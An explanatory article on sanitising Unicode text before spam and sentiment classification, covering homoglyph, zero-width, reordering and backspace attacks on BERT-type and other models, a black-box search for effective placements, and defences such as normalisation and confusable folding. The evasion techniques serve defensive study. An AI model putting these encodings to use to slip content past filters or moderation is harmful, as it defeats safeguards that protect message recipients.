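# Sanitising unusual characters before text classification: effects on spam and sentiment models

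## How a classifier reads text and why that differs from what a person sees

A text classifier is a program that takes a piece of writing and returns a label. A spam filter labels messages "spam" or "not spam", and a sentiment model labels reviews or posts positive or negative. Sanitising means removing or replacing characters by fixed rules before a classifier reads the text. Engineers do this because one visible sentence can reach the classifier in a huge number of forms. The security researcher Nicholas Boucher and colleagues call that number "near-infinite" on their web page *Most Text-Based ML Systems Are Broken*. A person sees the same words every time, but the classifier receives different input and sometimes returns a different label.

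### Code points, glyphs and scripts

Computers store text as numbers. Almost all current software takes those numbers from Unicode, a standard that assigns each character an integer called a code point, written in base sixteen after the prefix "U+". The Latin letter a, for example, is U+0061. Unicode has room for 1,114,112 code points, and *Announcing the Unicode Standard, Version 18.0* (Unicode Consortium, 2026) gives the total so far as 172,808 characters. To store or send text, software turns code points into bytes, usually with UTF-8, which uses one byte for a plain English letter and two for a Cyrillic one.

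A person reading text on a screen sees glyphs, the shapes that a font supplies for characters. According to the *General Structure* chapter of the Unicode Standard, Unicode encodes the characters, while font makers decide their shapes. *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (Boucher, 2024) describes how software displays text. It decodes the bytes into code points, looks up the characters, carries out any control characters among them and draws the glyphs. An ordinary text classifier works from the code points and never receives the shapes that a person sees.

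Many code points share a shape because they belong to different scripts, which are sets of letters that people use together to write languages. In most fonts, Latin o, Cyrillic о and Greek ο look the same or nearly so. Characters like these are called homoglyphs. Unicode's designers kept them separate deliberately, and they are not going to be merged. Many older encodings already distinguished the three letters, and text has to survive conversion to Unicode and back. Merging look-alikes would also break conversion between upper and lower case. Three capital letters share one barred-D shape but have different lower-case forms, so software would have no way to determine which small letter a merged capital should become.

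Accents add another kind of duplication. A combining mark is a character that attaches to the one before it, so a plain U followed by U+0308 appears as Ü. Some accented letters also have their own code point, such as U+00DC for Ü, and a reader cannot tell the two forms apart. Two people with different keyboards may therefore send different code points for the same word, even when neither is an attacker. Unicode also sets no limit on how many combining marks can follow one letter.

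Some characters are invisible, and most of these have legitimate uses. According to the Unicode Standard's *Special Areas and Format Characters* chapter, the zero-width space, U+200B, marks possible line breaks in languages such as Thai and Khmer, which put no visible space between words. The zero-width non-joiner, U+200C, keeps neighbouring letters from joining up, as Persian sometimes requires. But software generally accepts any number of these characters anywhere in a text. Boucher prints the string "123" with 97 non-joiners after it, so a person sees three characters while a program processes 100. Variation selectors are invisible characters that pick between versions of a glyph. Unicode 18.0 recommends making improper uses of them visible because, according to the Unicode Consortium, researchers have used sequences of them to attack AI applications.

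### From code points to a label

A model does arithmetic, so a tokeniser must first cut the text into tokens that have numbers attached. Tokens may be words or parts of words, and each comes from a fixed vocabulary. Song and Zhou (2021), in *A Fast WordPiece Tokenization System*, explain WordPiece, the tokenisation method behind BERT, a widely used language model from Google. WordPiece first splits the text at spaces and punctuation. Starting at the beginning of each word, it takes the longest piece that is in its vocabulary, then does the same with the rest of the word. Two hash signs mark a piece that continues a word. With a vocabulary of a, abcd, ##b, ##bc and ##z, the string "abcz" becomes a, ##bc, ##z. epfLLM's *megatron.tokenizer.bert_tokenization.WordpieceTokenizer* page gives the example of "unaffable", which becomes un, ##aff, ##able.

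Suppose a classifier's vocabulary contains free, prize, fr, ##e and a separate piece for the Cyrillic letter е. A spammer sends the message "free prize" twice, the second time with a Cyrillic е as the third letter.

| Stage | All Latin letters | One Cyrillic е |
|---|---|---|
| On the screen | free prize | frеe prize |
| Code points of the first word | U+0066 U+0072 U+0065 U+0065 | U+0066 U+0072 U+0435 U+0065 |
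| Bytes of the first word in UTF-8 | 66 72 65 65 | 66 72 D0 B5 65 |
| Tokens | free, prize | fr, ##е (Cyrillic), ##e, prize |

For each token, the model looks up a vector, a list of numbers learned in training, and combines the vectors into a score. Real models combine them in complicated ways, but plain addition is enough to show the effect. Suppose that after training "free" and "prize" are worth two points each, because both turn up often in spam, and the small fragments are worth zero. The filter flags anything with three points or more. The all-Latin message scores four and goes to the spam folder. The altered message differs from it at the third code point, before the model has computed anything, so it scores only two and reaches the inbox.

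An invisible character in the middle of "free" would break the match in the same way. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), a study of programs that detect AI-written text, treats both tricks together because each changes the tokens without changing what a reader sees. The results can be odd, as when Boucher typed "paypal" with one Cyrillic а into Google Translate and got "папа", the Russian word for father.

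The damage depends on the tokeniser and the model. If the vocabulary lacks a Cyrillic letter, WordPiece replaces the whole word with a marker for unknown text, while BPE replaces only the letter, according to Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation*. *Beyond Two Bytes per Letter* (2026) found that newer tokenisers have learned many more Cyrillic pieces than older ones. Changing the tokens does not always change the model's answer. In *TokSuite* (2025), homoglyphs in English text reduced the language models' performance by an average of only 0.11.

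Most text classification uses one of four types of model. A bag-of-words model ignores word order and counts only words that occurred in its training data, so any other word contributes nothing. fastText, a library from Facebook's research lab, averages learned vectors for the words. It can optionally add vectors for short runs of letters within them, which may leave a damaged word partly recognisable. BERT-type transformers take sub-word tokens and use attention, which calculates each token's vector using the others, so the intact words around a broken one can partly make up for it. Large language models such as the GPT family are also transformers, built to generate text, but an engineer can use one as a classifier by asking it for a label. BERT splits text with WordPiece and the GPT models with BPE, according to the survey *Between words and characters* (2021).

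### Spam, sentiment and the cost of mistakes

Spam classifiers return either a verdict or a score that somebody must turn into a verdict by setting a threshold. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, tested commercial services of both kinds. Plino answered "spam" or "ham" (legitimate mail). Spam Hunter gave a score from 0 to 10, and its vendor recommended treating anything above 6 as spam. OOPSpam's scale ran to 6, with a threshold of 3. A sentiment model typically returns positive, negative and perhaps neutral, often with a probability for each. None of these labels marks a text as unwanted, and the analyst needs negative and positive reviews alike to be labelled correctly.

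Spam and sentiment classifiers differ more in who writes the text they read than in their outputs. A spammer earns nothing from a message that the filter stops, and so has good reason to alter it and try again. Boucher mentions that the developers of SpamAssassin, an open-source filter, were already discussing zero-width characters in 2018, after these had turned up in sextortion scams. *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* (2025) examined about 385 phishing emails and found long random strings, hidden from the reader, in 58 of them and look-alike letters (homoglyphs) in one. This suggests that homoglyphs are rarer in practice than in research papers. It does not establish how common encoding tricks are, because this is one modest collection and the hidden strings seem to have been ordinary characters that the email kept out of view.

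Most people who write reviews aren't trying to evade a filter. If a review contains an emoji or an accented letter, the writer wanted it there, and an emoji may express most of the opinion. One exception is a seller of fake reviews who needs to get past moderation. Some writers also swap letters for reasons unrelated to fraud. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026), for example, puts homoglyphs into text to disguise an author's style for privacy.

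If a spam filter misses a scam, the recipient may lose money, and if it blocks a bank's login code, a customer cannot get into their account. No single setting suits both cases, so Salman and colleagues recommend different ones for banking messages, where false alarms do the most harm, and for traffic heavy with marketing, where catching more spam is worth some false alarms. In sentiment analysis, one misread review among thousands barely changes an average, but a model that misreads all the reviews in one language harms the shop or film being reviewed.

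### Counting the errors

The best of the freely downloadable models that Salman and colleagues ran, satish860_sms, makes a convenient example. They gave it 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones, all clean text, meaning text that no attacker had altered. Their published rates correspond to these counts:

| | Flagged as spam | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 4,528 | 472 |
| Legitimate | 32 | 4,968 |

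The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of spam that the model catches (4,528 out of 5,000, or 90.56%). The false positive rate is the share of legitimate messages that it wrongly flags (32 out of 5,000, or 0.64%). Precision is the share of flagged messages that are spam (4,528 out of 4,560, or 99.3%). Precision also depends on the mix of messages, and it falls when spam is rare. An attack on spam lowers the true positive rate, while clumsy sanitising may raise the false positive rate, so evaluating a defence requires both.

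All three figures apply to a single threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen spam message scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random scoring gives 0.5. For example, if two spam messages score 0.9 and 0.4 and two legitimate ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the spam message scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

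A filter can fail without any change in its AUROC. Halving all four scores preserves their ranking, so the AUROC is still 0.75, but a filter with its threshold at 0.5 now catches nothing. AUROC also requires fine-grained scores, which the table of counts above does not contain. Salman and colleagues could not draw full curves for the commercial services, which returned only coarse whole-number scores and limited the number of messages anyone could submit.

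### The attacker

The relevant attacker can send text to the classifier and may see its verdict, but cannot inspect the model's weights or influence its training data. Security researchers call this a black-box setting. An attacker who sees verdicts can still try variants until one gets through. The attacker wants the classifier to mislabel their own message. Boucher also built inputs that slow a model down, but a spammer gains little from a slow filter.

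The attacker's main constraint is that a person must still be able to understand the message. An encoding attack changes code points in a way the reader does not notice, while a visible edit such as "fr3e" is noticeable but still readable. Salman and colleagues allowed their visible edits to change at most one character in a keyword, and barred any change to web addresses, email addresses and phone numbers. The bar makes sense because a link with a swapped letter leads somewhere else, and the scammer loses the victim. Phishers sometimes deceive people by swapping letters in a link so that it resembles a trusted site's address but leads to their own site. An encoding attack on a spam filter instead deceives only the software, and the person reads the message as the sender intended.

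The altered characters also have to survive transmission. Salman and colleagues tested this by sending messages from a Samsung phone to another Android phone and to an iPhone, ten for each type of attack on each route, over both SMS and its internet-based successor, RCS. Homoglyphs and invisible characters arrived intact and displayed correctly. A control character that reverses the order of displayed text did not, because the sending app corrupted it as the message was being composed. The test was small, but it showed that nothing along those routes stripped out homoglyphs or zero-width characters, so whoever runs the classifier has to remove them.

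## The operations that make up a sanitiser

A sanitiser runs a text through a chain of small operations and returns the result. Each operation undoes a different kind of variation, so a chain that handles zero-width spaces may leave Cyrillic letters unchanged. Some operations delete characters, and others replace them with equivalents that Unicode defines or with the letters they resemble. A few try to reconstruct what the message looks like on a screen.

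### Deleting characters

The bluntest operation deletes everything outside ASCII, the first 128 code points, which hold the unaccented English letters, the digits, common punctuation and some control characters. If a spammer has put a zero-width space inside "free", this restores the word. If the spammer has typed "frее" with two Cyrillic letters, the operation deletes both and the classifier receives "fr". A no-break space, U+00A0, looks like an ordinary space but is outside ASCII, so "free prize" typed with one becomes "freeprize". The operation keeps ASCII control characters such as backspace, U+0008.

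Unicode also assigns every code point a general category, and a sanitiser can delete by category instead. Of the three categories that matter here, Cc contains 65 control codes inherited from older systems. Cf contains format characters, including the zero-width space, the joiners and the controls that set text direction. Mn contains marks that take up no width of their own, including combining accents and variation selectors. A sanitiser that deletes only Cf therefore leaves variation selectors in place. One that deletes all of Cc also removes line breaks, joining the last word of each line to the first word of the next.

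*Unicode Character Repertoire Subsets* (RFC 9839), a proposed internet standard by Bray and Hoffman, divides Cc more carefully. It keeps newline, carriage return and tab as "useful controls" and classes the other 62 as problematic. It also classes as problematic 2,048 surrogates, which have meaning only in pairs in UTF-16, and 66 noncharacters, which Unicode never intended for exchange between systems. It recommends rejecting a text that contains any of these code points, or replacing each one with a visible placeholder such as U+FFFD.

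Silent deletion is discouraged because it is a known security risk. Suppose a filter searches for "free" and the message contains f, r, the control code U+0001, e, e. The filter finds nothing, and if a later program deletes the control code, the word reappears after the check. This problem affects any check that runs before the deletion, but not a classifier that reads the text afterwards.

RFC 9839 is a minimum. Its strictest subset, "Unicode Assignables", still allows the zero-width space, every homoglyph and U+202E, a control that makes the text after it run from right to left.

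### Replacing characters with Unicode equivalents

Normalisation replaces characters according to rules in the Unicode standard. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025) defines two kinds of equivalence. Canonical equivalents, such as the two encodings of Ü, represent the same character and should always look the same. Compatibility equivalents represent the same character in a looser sense and may look different. For example, full-width letters, superscript digits and the joined letters "ﬁ" have ordinary letters or digits as compatibility equivalents.

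To normalise a text, software first splits each character into parts that cannot be split further. It then sorts the combining marks on each letter into a fixed order, so that a q with one dot above and one below comes out the same whichever dot the writer typed first. NFD stops here. NFC then rejoins letters and marks into single code points where it can. NFKD and NFKC work like NFD and NFC respectively, but also split compatibility characters.

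NFC turns U followed by U+0308 into U+00DC and leaves full-width "ｆｒｅｅ" alone, while NFKC turns "ｆｒｅｅ" into "free". NFKC also turns "2⁵" into "25", which is a different number. The Unicode Consortium warns that the K forms "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". Neither form removes a zero-width space. Both also leave "frее" unchanged because Unicode treats Cyrillic е and Latin e as unrelated characters, so running NFKC does not solve the problem of homoglyphs.

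### Replacing characters with look-alikes

Folding handles homoglyphs. It looks up each character in a confusables table and substitutes the character that the table gives. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025), or UTS #39, supplies both a large table and a procedure for using it. The procedure turns a text into a "skeleton", and two texts count as confusable if their skeletons match. Its core has four steps:

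1. Convert the text to NFD.
2. Delete every character with the property Default_Ignorable_Code_Point, which covers the zero-width space, the joiners, variation selectors and most other invisible characters.
3. Replace each remaining character with its prototype from the table, if it has one.
4. Convert the result to NFD again.

The sequence f, r, U+200B, U+0435, U+0435 is "free" written with a zero-width space and two Cyrillic letters. Steps 1 and 4 don't change it. Step 2 deletes the space and step 3 replaces both Cyrillic letters with Latin e, which gives the skeleton "free".

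The table garbles ordinary English because it maps capital I and the digit 1 to small l, and m to the pair rn. "Claim" becomes "Clairn" and "Important" becomes "lrnportant". This is harmless when software compares two skeletons, which is their purpose. The Unicode Consortium likens skeletons to hash codes and says they are not meant for display. But a classifier trained on normal text would receive many words absent from its training data.

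An engineer can avoid this problem by training the classifier on skeletons too, or by using a smaller table. *Attacking Only Half the Data* used 47 pairs, 26 starting from Cyrillic characters and 19 from Greek. The full Unicode list has 1,861 entries that map to an ASCII character.

Library functions called "skeleton" may also do less than the standard requires. *confusable detection.rs*, a Rust source file, runs steps 1, 3 and 4 with no separate step to delete invisible characters. The Unicode Consortium guarantees that the normalised form of existing characters will never change, but it does not guarantee this for the confusables table, and it tells anyone who stores skeletons to recompute them after an update. A classifier trained on text folded with one version could therefore receive slightly different text after an upgrade. The draft release notes in *Unicode 18.0.0* (2026) list no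 significant change to normalisation and only clarifications to the text of UTS #39.

Here is what five of these operations do to three disguised versions of "free" when each runs alone:

| Operation | frее (two Cyrillic letters) | fr + U+200B + ee | ｆｒｅｅ (full-width) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete non-ASCII | fr | free | nothing left |
| Delete category Cf | no change | free | no change |
| NFC | no change | no change | no change |
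| NFKC | no change | no change | free |
| Fold Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes | free | no change | no change |

### Spaces, display order and pictures of text

Collapsing whitespace means replacing every run of spaces, tabs and line breaks with a single space. It repairs "free     prize" but not "f r e e", where each gap is already one space wide.

The zero-width space is difficult to handle because it is meant to mark a boundary between words, but Unicode does not class it as whitespace. If a sanitiser deletes one between "claim" and "prize", the classifier receives "claimprize". Replacing it with an ordinary space keeps the words apart, but also turns a spammer's "free" with a zero-width space inside into "fr ee". No fixed rule for this character gets both cases right. Deletion is the usual choice for English, where writers rarely need the character.

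Direction controls and backspaces need different treatment, because deleting them can leave text that differs from what the reader saw. *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a message whose code points read "Send money to account", then U+202E, then 4321. The control reverses the digits on the screen, so the reader sees account 1234. A sanitiser that only deletes U+202E passes 4321 to the classifier. To get 1234, it must apply the Unicode Bidirectional Algorithm, which determines the display order of mixed left-to-right and right-to-left text, and output the characters in that order.

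The full UTS #39 procedure begins with this reordering, then runs the four steps above. The standard lets software skip the reordering for left-to-right text with no right-to-left letters. A spam filter should check for overrides before skipping it, because U+202E also reverses Latin letters.

Backspaces are simpler to resolve. The sanitiser copies characters to its output one at a time and removes the last one copied whenever it reaches a backspace (U+0008). In one of Boucher and colleagues' examples, the word "are" is encoded as a, k, U+0008, r, e. The sanitiser copies a and k, removes the k, then copies r and e. Deleting only the backspace would have left "akre".

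This is correct only if the recipient's software also treats a backspace as an erasure, and much software does not. *Most Text-Based ML Systems Are Broken* gives Python's print function as a setting where the trick works. Elsewhere the reader may see the k, in which case the sanitiser would delete visible text. For SMS neither operation seems urgent, and Salman and colleagues limited their invisible attacks to homoglyphs and zero-width characters.

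A more drastic method is to draw the text as an image and read it back with optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns pictures of writing into characters. *When Vision Fails* (2023) describes this as a step that engineers can add before an existing model. Drawing discards whatever a reader cannot see, so two encodings that produce the same picture give the OCR program the same input. This method needs no list of invisible characters or confusables table.

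OCR is a borderline case of sanitising because OCR programs are trained models and do not follow fixed rules. They can misread clean text, and they need far more computation than a table lookup. Boucher and colleagues caution that limited resources may rule out some defences.

### Order and repetition

The same operations in a different order can give a different result. If a sanitiser deletes non-ASCII characters and then runs NFKC, the full-width "ｆｒｅｅ" is deleted before NFKC can convert it. If NFKC runs first, it turns the word into ASCII "free", which the deletion leaves alone. Order also matters for accents. In NFC, the é of "frée" is a single letter, so deleting category Mn (nonspacing marks) doesn't affect it. After NFD, the accent is a separate character, and the same deletion yields "free".

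Lower-casing, which many classifiers apply anyway, should come after folding. Cyrillic capital В looks like Latin B, but its lower-case form в does not look like b. Folding first turns "Вuy" into "Buy" and then "buy", whereas lower-casing first produces "вuy", and there is no good reason for a table of look-alikes to map в to b. *confusable detection without nfkc*, a blog post by the developer paultendo, describes a project that folds before it lower-cases because the opposite order loses information about which characters look alike.

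Even two official Unicode tables can conflict. NFKC turns the long s (ſ) of old printed books into s, the letter it represents, while the confusables table turns it into f, the letter it resembles. A spammer's "caſh" therefore becomes "cash" if NFKC runs first and "cafh" if the confusables table is applied first. paultendo, in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, found 31 such conflicts, most of them styled versions of I, 0 and 1. The post recommends running NFKC first and then using the table only to reject suspicious usernames, never to rewrite them. A spam filter can't reject every message that contains an odd letter, so it may have to rewrite the text, in which case NFKC should still come first.

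A sanitiser s is idempotent if running it twice gives the same result as running it once, so that s(s(x)) = s(x). Each normalisation form is idempotent, and so is the skeleton procedure, but a chain of idempotent steps may not be. Suppose a sanitiser runs NFC and then deletes zero-width spaces, and the input is a, U+200B, U+0302, where the last character is a combining circumflex. NFC cannot join the accent to the a because the zero-width space is between them. The deletion makes them adjacent, but only a second run of the sanitiser joins them into the single character â. Deleting zero-width spaces before running NFC avoids this.

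Folding can also miss characters if it runs before accents are stripped. Cyrillic ё is Cyrillic е plus two dots. If the folding table has no entry for ё, stripping accents later leaves a plain Cyrillic е, which only a second run would fold. UTS #39 avoids this by decomposing characters before looking them up.

Mady, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DeBERTa-ConPara*, give a complete pipeline for a detector of AI-written text. It folds look-alikes, converts curly quotes, dashes and fractions to ASCII, applies NFKD, strips combining marks, recomposes with NFC, deletes all of category Cf and then collapses whitespace. They call the pipeline idempotent, but in the order they describe, a second run can change the output. If the input is two Korean letters, U+1100 and U+1161, separated by a zero-width space, the first run only removes the space, and the second joins the letters into one syllable, U+AC00.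 This would hardly matter on their English data.

Idempotence, meaning that a second run changes nothing, matters more where a mail gateway and a classifier both run the same sanitiser, because live messages then pass through it twice while the training data passed through once. An engineer can easily test for it by running the sanitiser twice over a large collection of messages. Any text that changes on the second run points to a mistake in the order of the operations.

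### What sanitising can guarantee

If a sanitiser s satisfies s(x′) = s(x) for every attacked version x′ of a clean message x, then f(s(x′)) = f(s(x)) for any classifier f.

If two texts are identical after sanitising, the classifier receives the same characters and returns the same label. A language model that picks its answers at random may answer differently each time, but the probabilities are the same. This holds however the model works and however the attacker searches. An attacker who sends a million such variants and reads every verdict learns nothing from them.

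The condition requires only that sanitising make x and x′ identical, so the sanitiser need not recover the original. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, sanitising restored 97% of documents byte for byte after zero-width characters had been inserted. The other 3% differed from their originals only because NFKC had also changed characters that were there before the attack. It would make the same changes to the clean copy, so by that account the condition still holds for these documents.

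Mady and colleagues found the same effect when they sanitised a sample of 1,892 rows from RAID, a collection of human and AI-written texts with attacked copies. More than a third of the rows became exact duplicates, leaving 1,223 distinct texts. They attribute the duplicates to attacks that used homoglyphs, zero-width spaces and altered whitespace.

The guarantee is only that the classifier will give a clean message and its disguised versions the same label, not that the label will be correct. If the classifier misses a spam message in its clean form, it will also miss every disguised version. A sanitiser that deletes the entire text meets the condition but is useless. When the condition holds, accuracy against the worst attack equals accuracy on sanitised clean text, which an engineer can measure without building any attacks.

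A sanitiser also meets the condition only for a particular set of attacks. Deleting non-ASCII characters meets it for zero-width spaces inserted into English, because "free" comes out as "free" either way. Deletion fails for homoglyphs, where the clean word stays "free" and the attacked one becomes "fr". It also leaves "fr3e" unchanged, because every character is ASCII. The 47-pair table folds a Greek look-alike of capital I but omits the Cyrillic one, U+0406, so "Іnvoice" spelled with that letter gets through unchanged. The classifier may still label a message outside the set correctly, but that result is due to the model rather than the sanitiser.

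### Collisions, stability and fidelity

The same proof shows that a sanitiser can make some errors unavoidable. If two clean messages x and z should have different labels but s(x) = s(z), the classifier must give both the same label, so it gets at least one wrong, however it is trained. For example, if a sanitiser deletes emoji, a sentiment model receives both "The food was 😀" and "The food was 😡" as "The food was".

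The UTS #39 skeleton creates collisions within plain English. It converts m to rn, so "modem" and "modern" both become "rnodern". Similarly, "Ill" and "111" both become "lll". One variant of the procedure in paultendo's post omits the rule for m to reduce false alarms.

Part of the problem is that the method treats resemblance as transitive. If X matches Y and Y matches Z, then X matches Z, even if X and Z look less like each other than like Y. The Unicode Consortium acknowledges that this sometimes makes the test too inclusive, but it chose the method because measuring degrees of resemblance would need much more computation and better data.

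Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, studied this trade-off for typing errors. Their attacker may make one edit inside each word of a sentence, leaving its first and last letters unchanged. Even "the movie was miserable" then has 431,842,320 variants. Like a sanitiser, their defence uses a fixed function, which they call an encoding, to map each sentence to a simpler one. A model trained on the simpler sentences then assigns the label.

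An encoding s can be judged by its stability and fidelity. Stability measures how often a sentence x and all its attacked versions x′ receive the same encoding, so that s(x′) = s(x). Fidelity measures how well the encoding keeps different sentences apart, so that a model can still classify clean text. Mapping every sentence to one output gives perfect stability but no fidelity, while leaving every sentence unchanged gives perfect fidelity but no stability.

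The encoding from Jones and colleagues puts words into clusters and replaces each word with the most common member of its cluster. The words "at" and "aunt" share the typo "aut". If they are in separate clusters, "aut" can belong to only one of them, and Jones and colleagues assign it to the cluster of the more common word, "at". An attacker can then turn "aunt" into "at" by misspelling it as "aut".

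The stability score is minus the average number of encodings that an attacker can reach from a word, weighted by how common the word is. Suppose "at" and "aunt" are the only two words, making up 90% and 10% of the text, and "aut" is their only shared typo. The words score −(0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) = −1.1 if they have separate encodings and −1, the best possible score, if they share one.

To calculate fidelity, each word is represented as a vector with a 1 in its own position, and each cluster as the weighted average of its words. The fidelity score is minus the average squared distance from a word to its cluster. Keeping the words separate loses no information and scores 0. The merged cluster is at (0.9, 0.1), at a squared distance of 0.02 from "at" and 1.62 from "aunt", so it scores −(0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1.62) = −0.18.

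The total is γ times fidelity plus (1 − γ) times stability, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. With γ at 0.3, the value that Jones and colleagues used, merging scores −0.754 and separation −0.77, so the words merge. With γ at 0.5, merging scores −0.59 and separation −0.55, so the words stay apart.

Setting γ to 0 puts two words in the same cluster if they share a typo or are linked by a chain of pairs that do. "At" and "about" therefore end up in the same cluster although they have no typo in common. Forced transitivity merges characters similarly in UTS #39.

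The results for BERT on SST-2, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative, show how much accuracy the model loses when it is made stable. For the clustered versions, the last column gives accuracy against every permitted attack. Checking every attack was infeasible for plain BERT, so its figure comes from a limited search and the true accuracy could be lower.

| System | Accuracy on clean reviews | Accuracy under attack |
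|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 93.8% | 8.7% or less |
| Clusters for maximum stability | 80.6% | 80.1% |
| Clusters with γ = 0.3 | 83.1% | 80.7% |

The clusters lower performance by more than ten points on clean reviews and raise it by about seventy under attack. Giving up a little stability for more fidelity improved both results, because the gain in fidelity outweighed the effect of the few additional attacks that succeeded.

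The trade-off is unusually severe for these attacks because they are visible misspellings. Many English words have similar spellings, so changing one letter often turns a word into another real word, or into a typo that several words share. But Cyrillic letters and zero-width spaces hardly ever occur in real English words. Folding these characters, as when "frее" becomes "free", therefore turns a disguised word back into the original and seldom merges two English words, provided the table leaves ordinary Latin letters alone.

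## What unusual characters do to models that receive them unsanitised

A sanitiser is worth running only if classifiers do badly without one. Their performance on unsanitised text depends largely on the tokeniser, which may delete some unusual characters and pass others to the model.

### Four encoding attacks

Boucher and colleagues divide encoding attacks into four classes. An invisible-character attack inserts characters such as the zero-width space, and a homoglyph attack replaces letters with look-alikes. A reordering attack stores letters in the wrong order and adds direction controls that make the screen show them in the right one. A deletion attack inserts extra letters and follows each with a backspace that erases it from the display. All four can disguise "free":

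| Attack | Code points sent, in order | On the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible character | f, r, U+200B, e, e | free |
| Homoglyph | f, r, U+0435, e | frеe |
| Reordering | U+202E, e, e, r, f, U+202C | free |
| Deletion | f, r, x, U+0008, e, e | free |

An invisible character left between two words usually becomes a marker for unknown text, and the words on either side stay intact. Inside a word it does more harm because it also splits the word into pieces. Boucher and colleagues put one zero-width joiner after the first letter of "about" in "And I think about my father" and gave the sentence to a Facebook translation model. The French output contained "un bout de course", so the model had apparently received "bout" as a separate piece.

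With a homoglyph, the model gets the unknown marker, or a vector learned from few examples if the vocabulary has a token containing the look-alike. With a reordering, the model processes "eerf" along with the direction controls. With a deletion, it processes "frxee" and the backspace, because the x is removed only when the text is displayed.

Deletions are the hardest of the four to use, because most software leaves out erased text when it is copied and pasted, so the attacker has to submit the raw code points directly. Reorderings work in many programs, but Salman and colleagues' phone test showed that they don't work in text messages.

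Criminals have used some of these characters, as in the sextortion scams that SpamAssassin's developers discussed. *Fall of Giants* (Pajola and Conti, 2021) describes another case. In late 2018 the email security company Avanan found phishers putting zero-width characters in the middle of malicious links, which got the links past the checks in Microsoft's Office 365. Presumably the victims' software ignored the extra characters when it opened the links, or the phishers would have gained nothing. Scammers have also used direction controls to disguise the extensions of malicious files, according to Boucher and colleagues, but that trick is meant to fool people, not filters. These individual cases don't show how much spam contains such characters.

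### How an attacker chooses the changes

A few well-placed characters can do more damage than many random ones. Boucher and colleagues choose the placements using differential evolution, a search method that needs only the model's outputs. Their program starts with 32 random sets of changes to a text and scores each by how far it moves the output in the direction the attacker wants. In every round, it builds an alternative to each set by mixing parts of the others, and keeps the alternative if it scores at least as well. After at most ten rounds, it returns the best set. That works out to about 350 queries per search, which is easy against a model on the attacker's own computer but slow against a service that limits submissions.

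The experiments allowed up to five changes per text. Each change was one invisible character, one homoglyph, one extra letter with its backspace, or one swap of neighbouring letters. A swap needs ten invisible control characters.

For sentiment, Boucher and colleagues attacked a DistilBERT model (a smaller version of BERT) trained on Emotion, a dataset of short texts with six possible labels. They took the first 500 test entries and tried to force each of the six labels in turn. With five changes, the most effective technique succeeded in 79.2% of attempts. Roughly one attempt in six would succeed without any change, because one of the six targets is the label the model already gives. The rise from about 17% to 79% is still very large for five changes that a reader would not notice.

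Invisible characters had no effect on this model, on a BERT model that finds names in text, or on IBM's detector of toxic comments. The IBM detector is the closest of the three to a spam filter, because people who write abuse want to get past it. Homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions reduced its performance by up to 75% on 250 toxic sentences. The detector gave "You are a coward and a fool" a 96.8% probability of being toxic, and five deletions lowered this to 8.2%.

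But invisible characters severely disrupted a RoBERTa model that classified whether two sentences contradict each other. RoBERTa is related to BERT and uses a different tokeniser. Five zero-width spaces cut the model's probability for a correct "contradiction" label from 99.8% to 0.3%.

With five changes, attacks that aimed for a particular label on the same RoBERTa model succeeded up to 80.0% of the time when the attacker saw the model's probabilities and up to 79.6% when the attacker saw only the predicted label. A spam filter would therefore gain little protection from hiding its scores, at least against somebody who can keep submitting messages.

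### Zero-width characters and sentiment services

Pajola and Conti's program looks up each word with VADER, a free sentiment analyser that uses rules and a word list, and alters only the words VADER scores as negative. The attack involves no search. One version puts a single zero-width character in the middle of each negative word, and the other puts one between every pair of adjacent letters.

They first tried this on models they had trained on Sentiment140, a collection of 1.6 million tweets labelled positive or negative. The table gives results for their recurrent neural networks, which process tokens one after another. Each figure is the share of about 75,000 negative tweets that the network labelled positive.

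| Tokens | Unknown tokens | Original tweets | One character per negative word | One between all letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Discarded | 6.93% | 37.75% | 37.19% |
| Words | Marked as unknown | 6.25% | 37.29% | 36.62% |
| Single characters | Discarded | 5.27% | 3.72% | 3.72% |
| Single characters | Marked as unknown | 7.57% | 12.53% | 21.34% |

A single zero-width character stops the word-based networks from recognising a word, and adding more does no further harm. A character-based network still receives the letters h, a, t and e. If it marks unknown characters, the damage grows with the number of markers between the letters, but if it discards them, the attack fails completely. Pajola and Conti conclude that models that mark unknown tokens are generally more vulnerable, but their figures support this only for the character-based networks, because the two word-based ones did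 equally badly.

A network that discards zero-width characters should score the same on attacked and original tweets, but in the table its error rate fell from 5.27% to 3.72%. The two attacks gave identical results, as they should. The most likely explanation for the drop is that the program changed something else, perhaps the spacing, when it split the tweets into words and rejoined them.

No attack in this test succeeded on more than 38% of tweets, partly because the program altered only words that are negative by themselves. Some tweets, such as "not what I paid for", are negative because of how their words combine.

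Pajola and Conti then sent 1,094 hateful tweets to four commercial sentiment services. Each tweet contained at least one word that VADER scores as negative. The table gives the median negativity score, where a higher number means more negative.

| Service | Original | One character per negative word | One between all letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Google Cloud Natural Language | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
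| IBM Watson Natural Language Understanding | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Microsoft Text Analytics | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

Google's scores drop with the first unusual character and then stop falling, like those of the word-based networks. IBM's and Microsoft's scores keep falling as more are added, like those of the character-based network that marks unknown characters. Amazon's scores are consistent with the service discarding zero-width characters. These readings are inferences, since nobody outside the companies could inspect the tokenisers.

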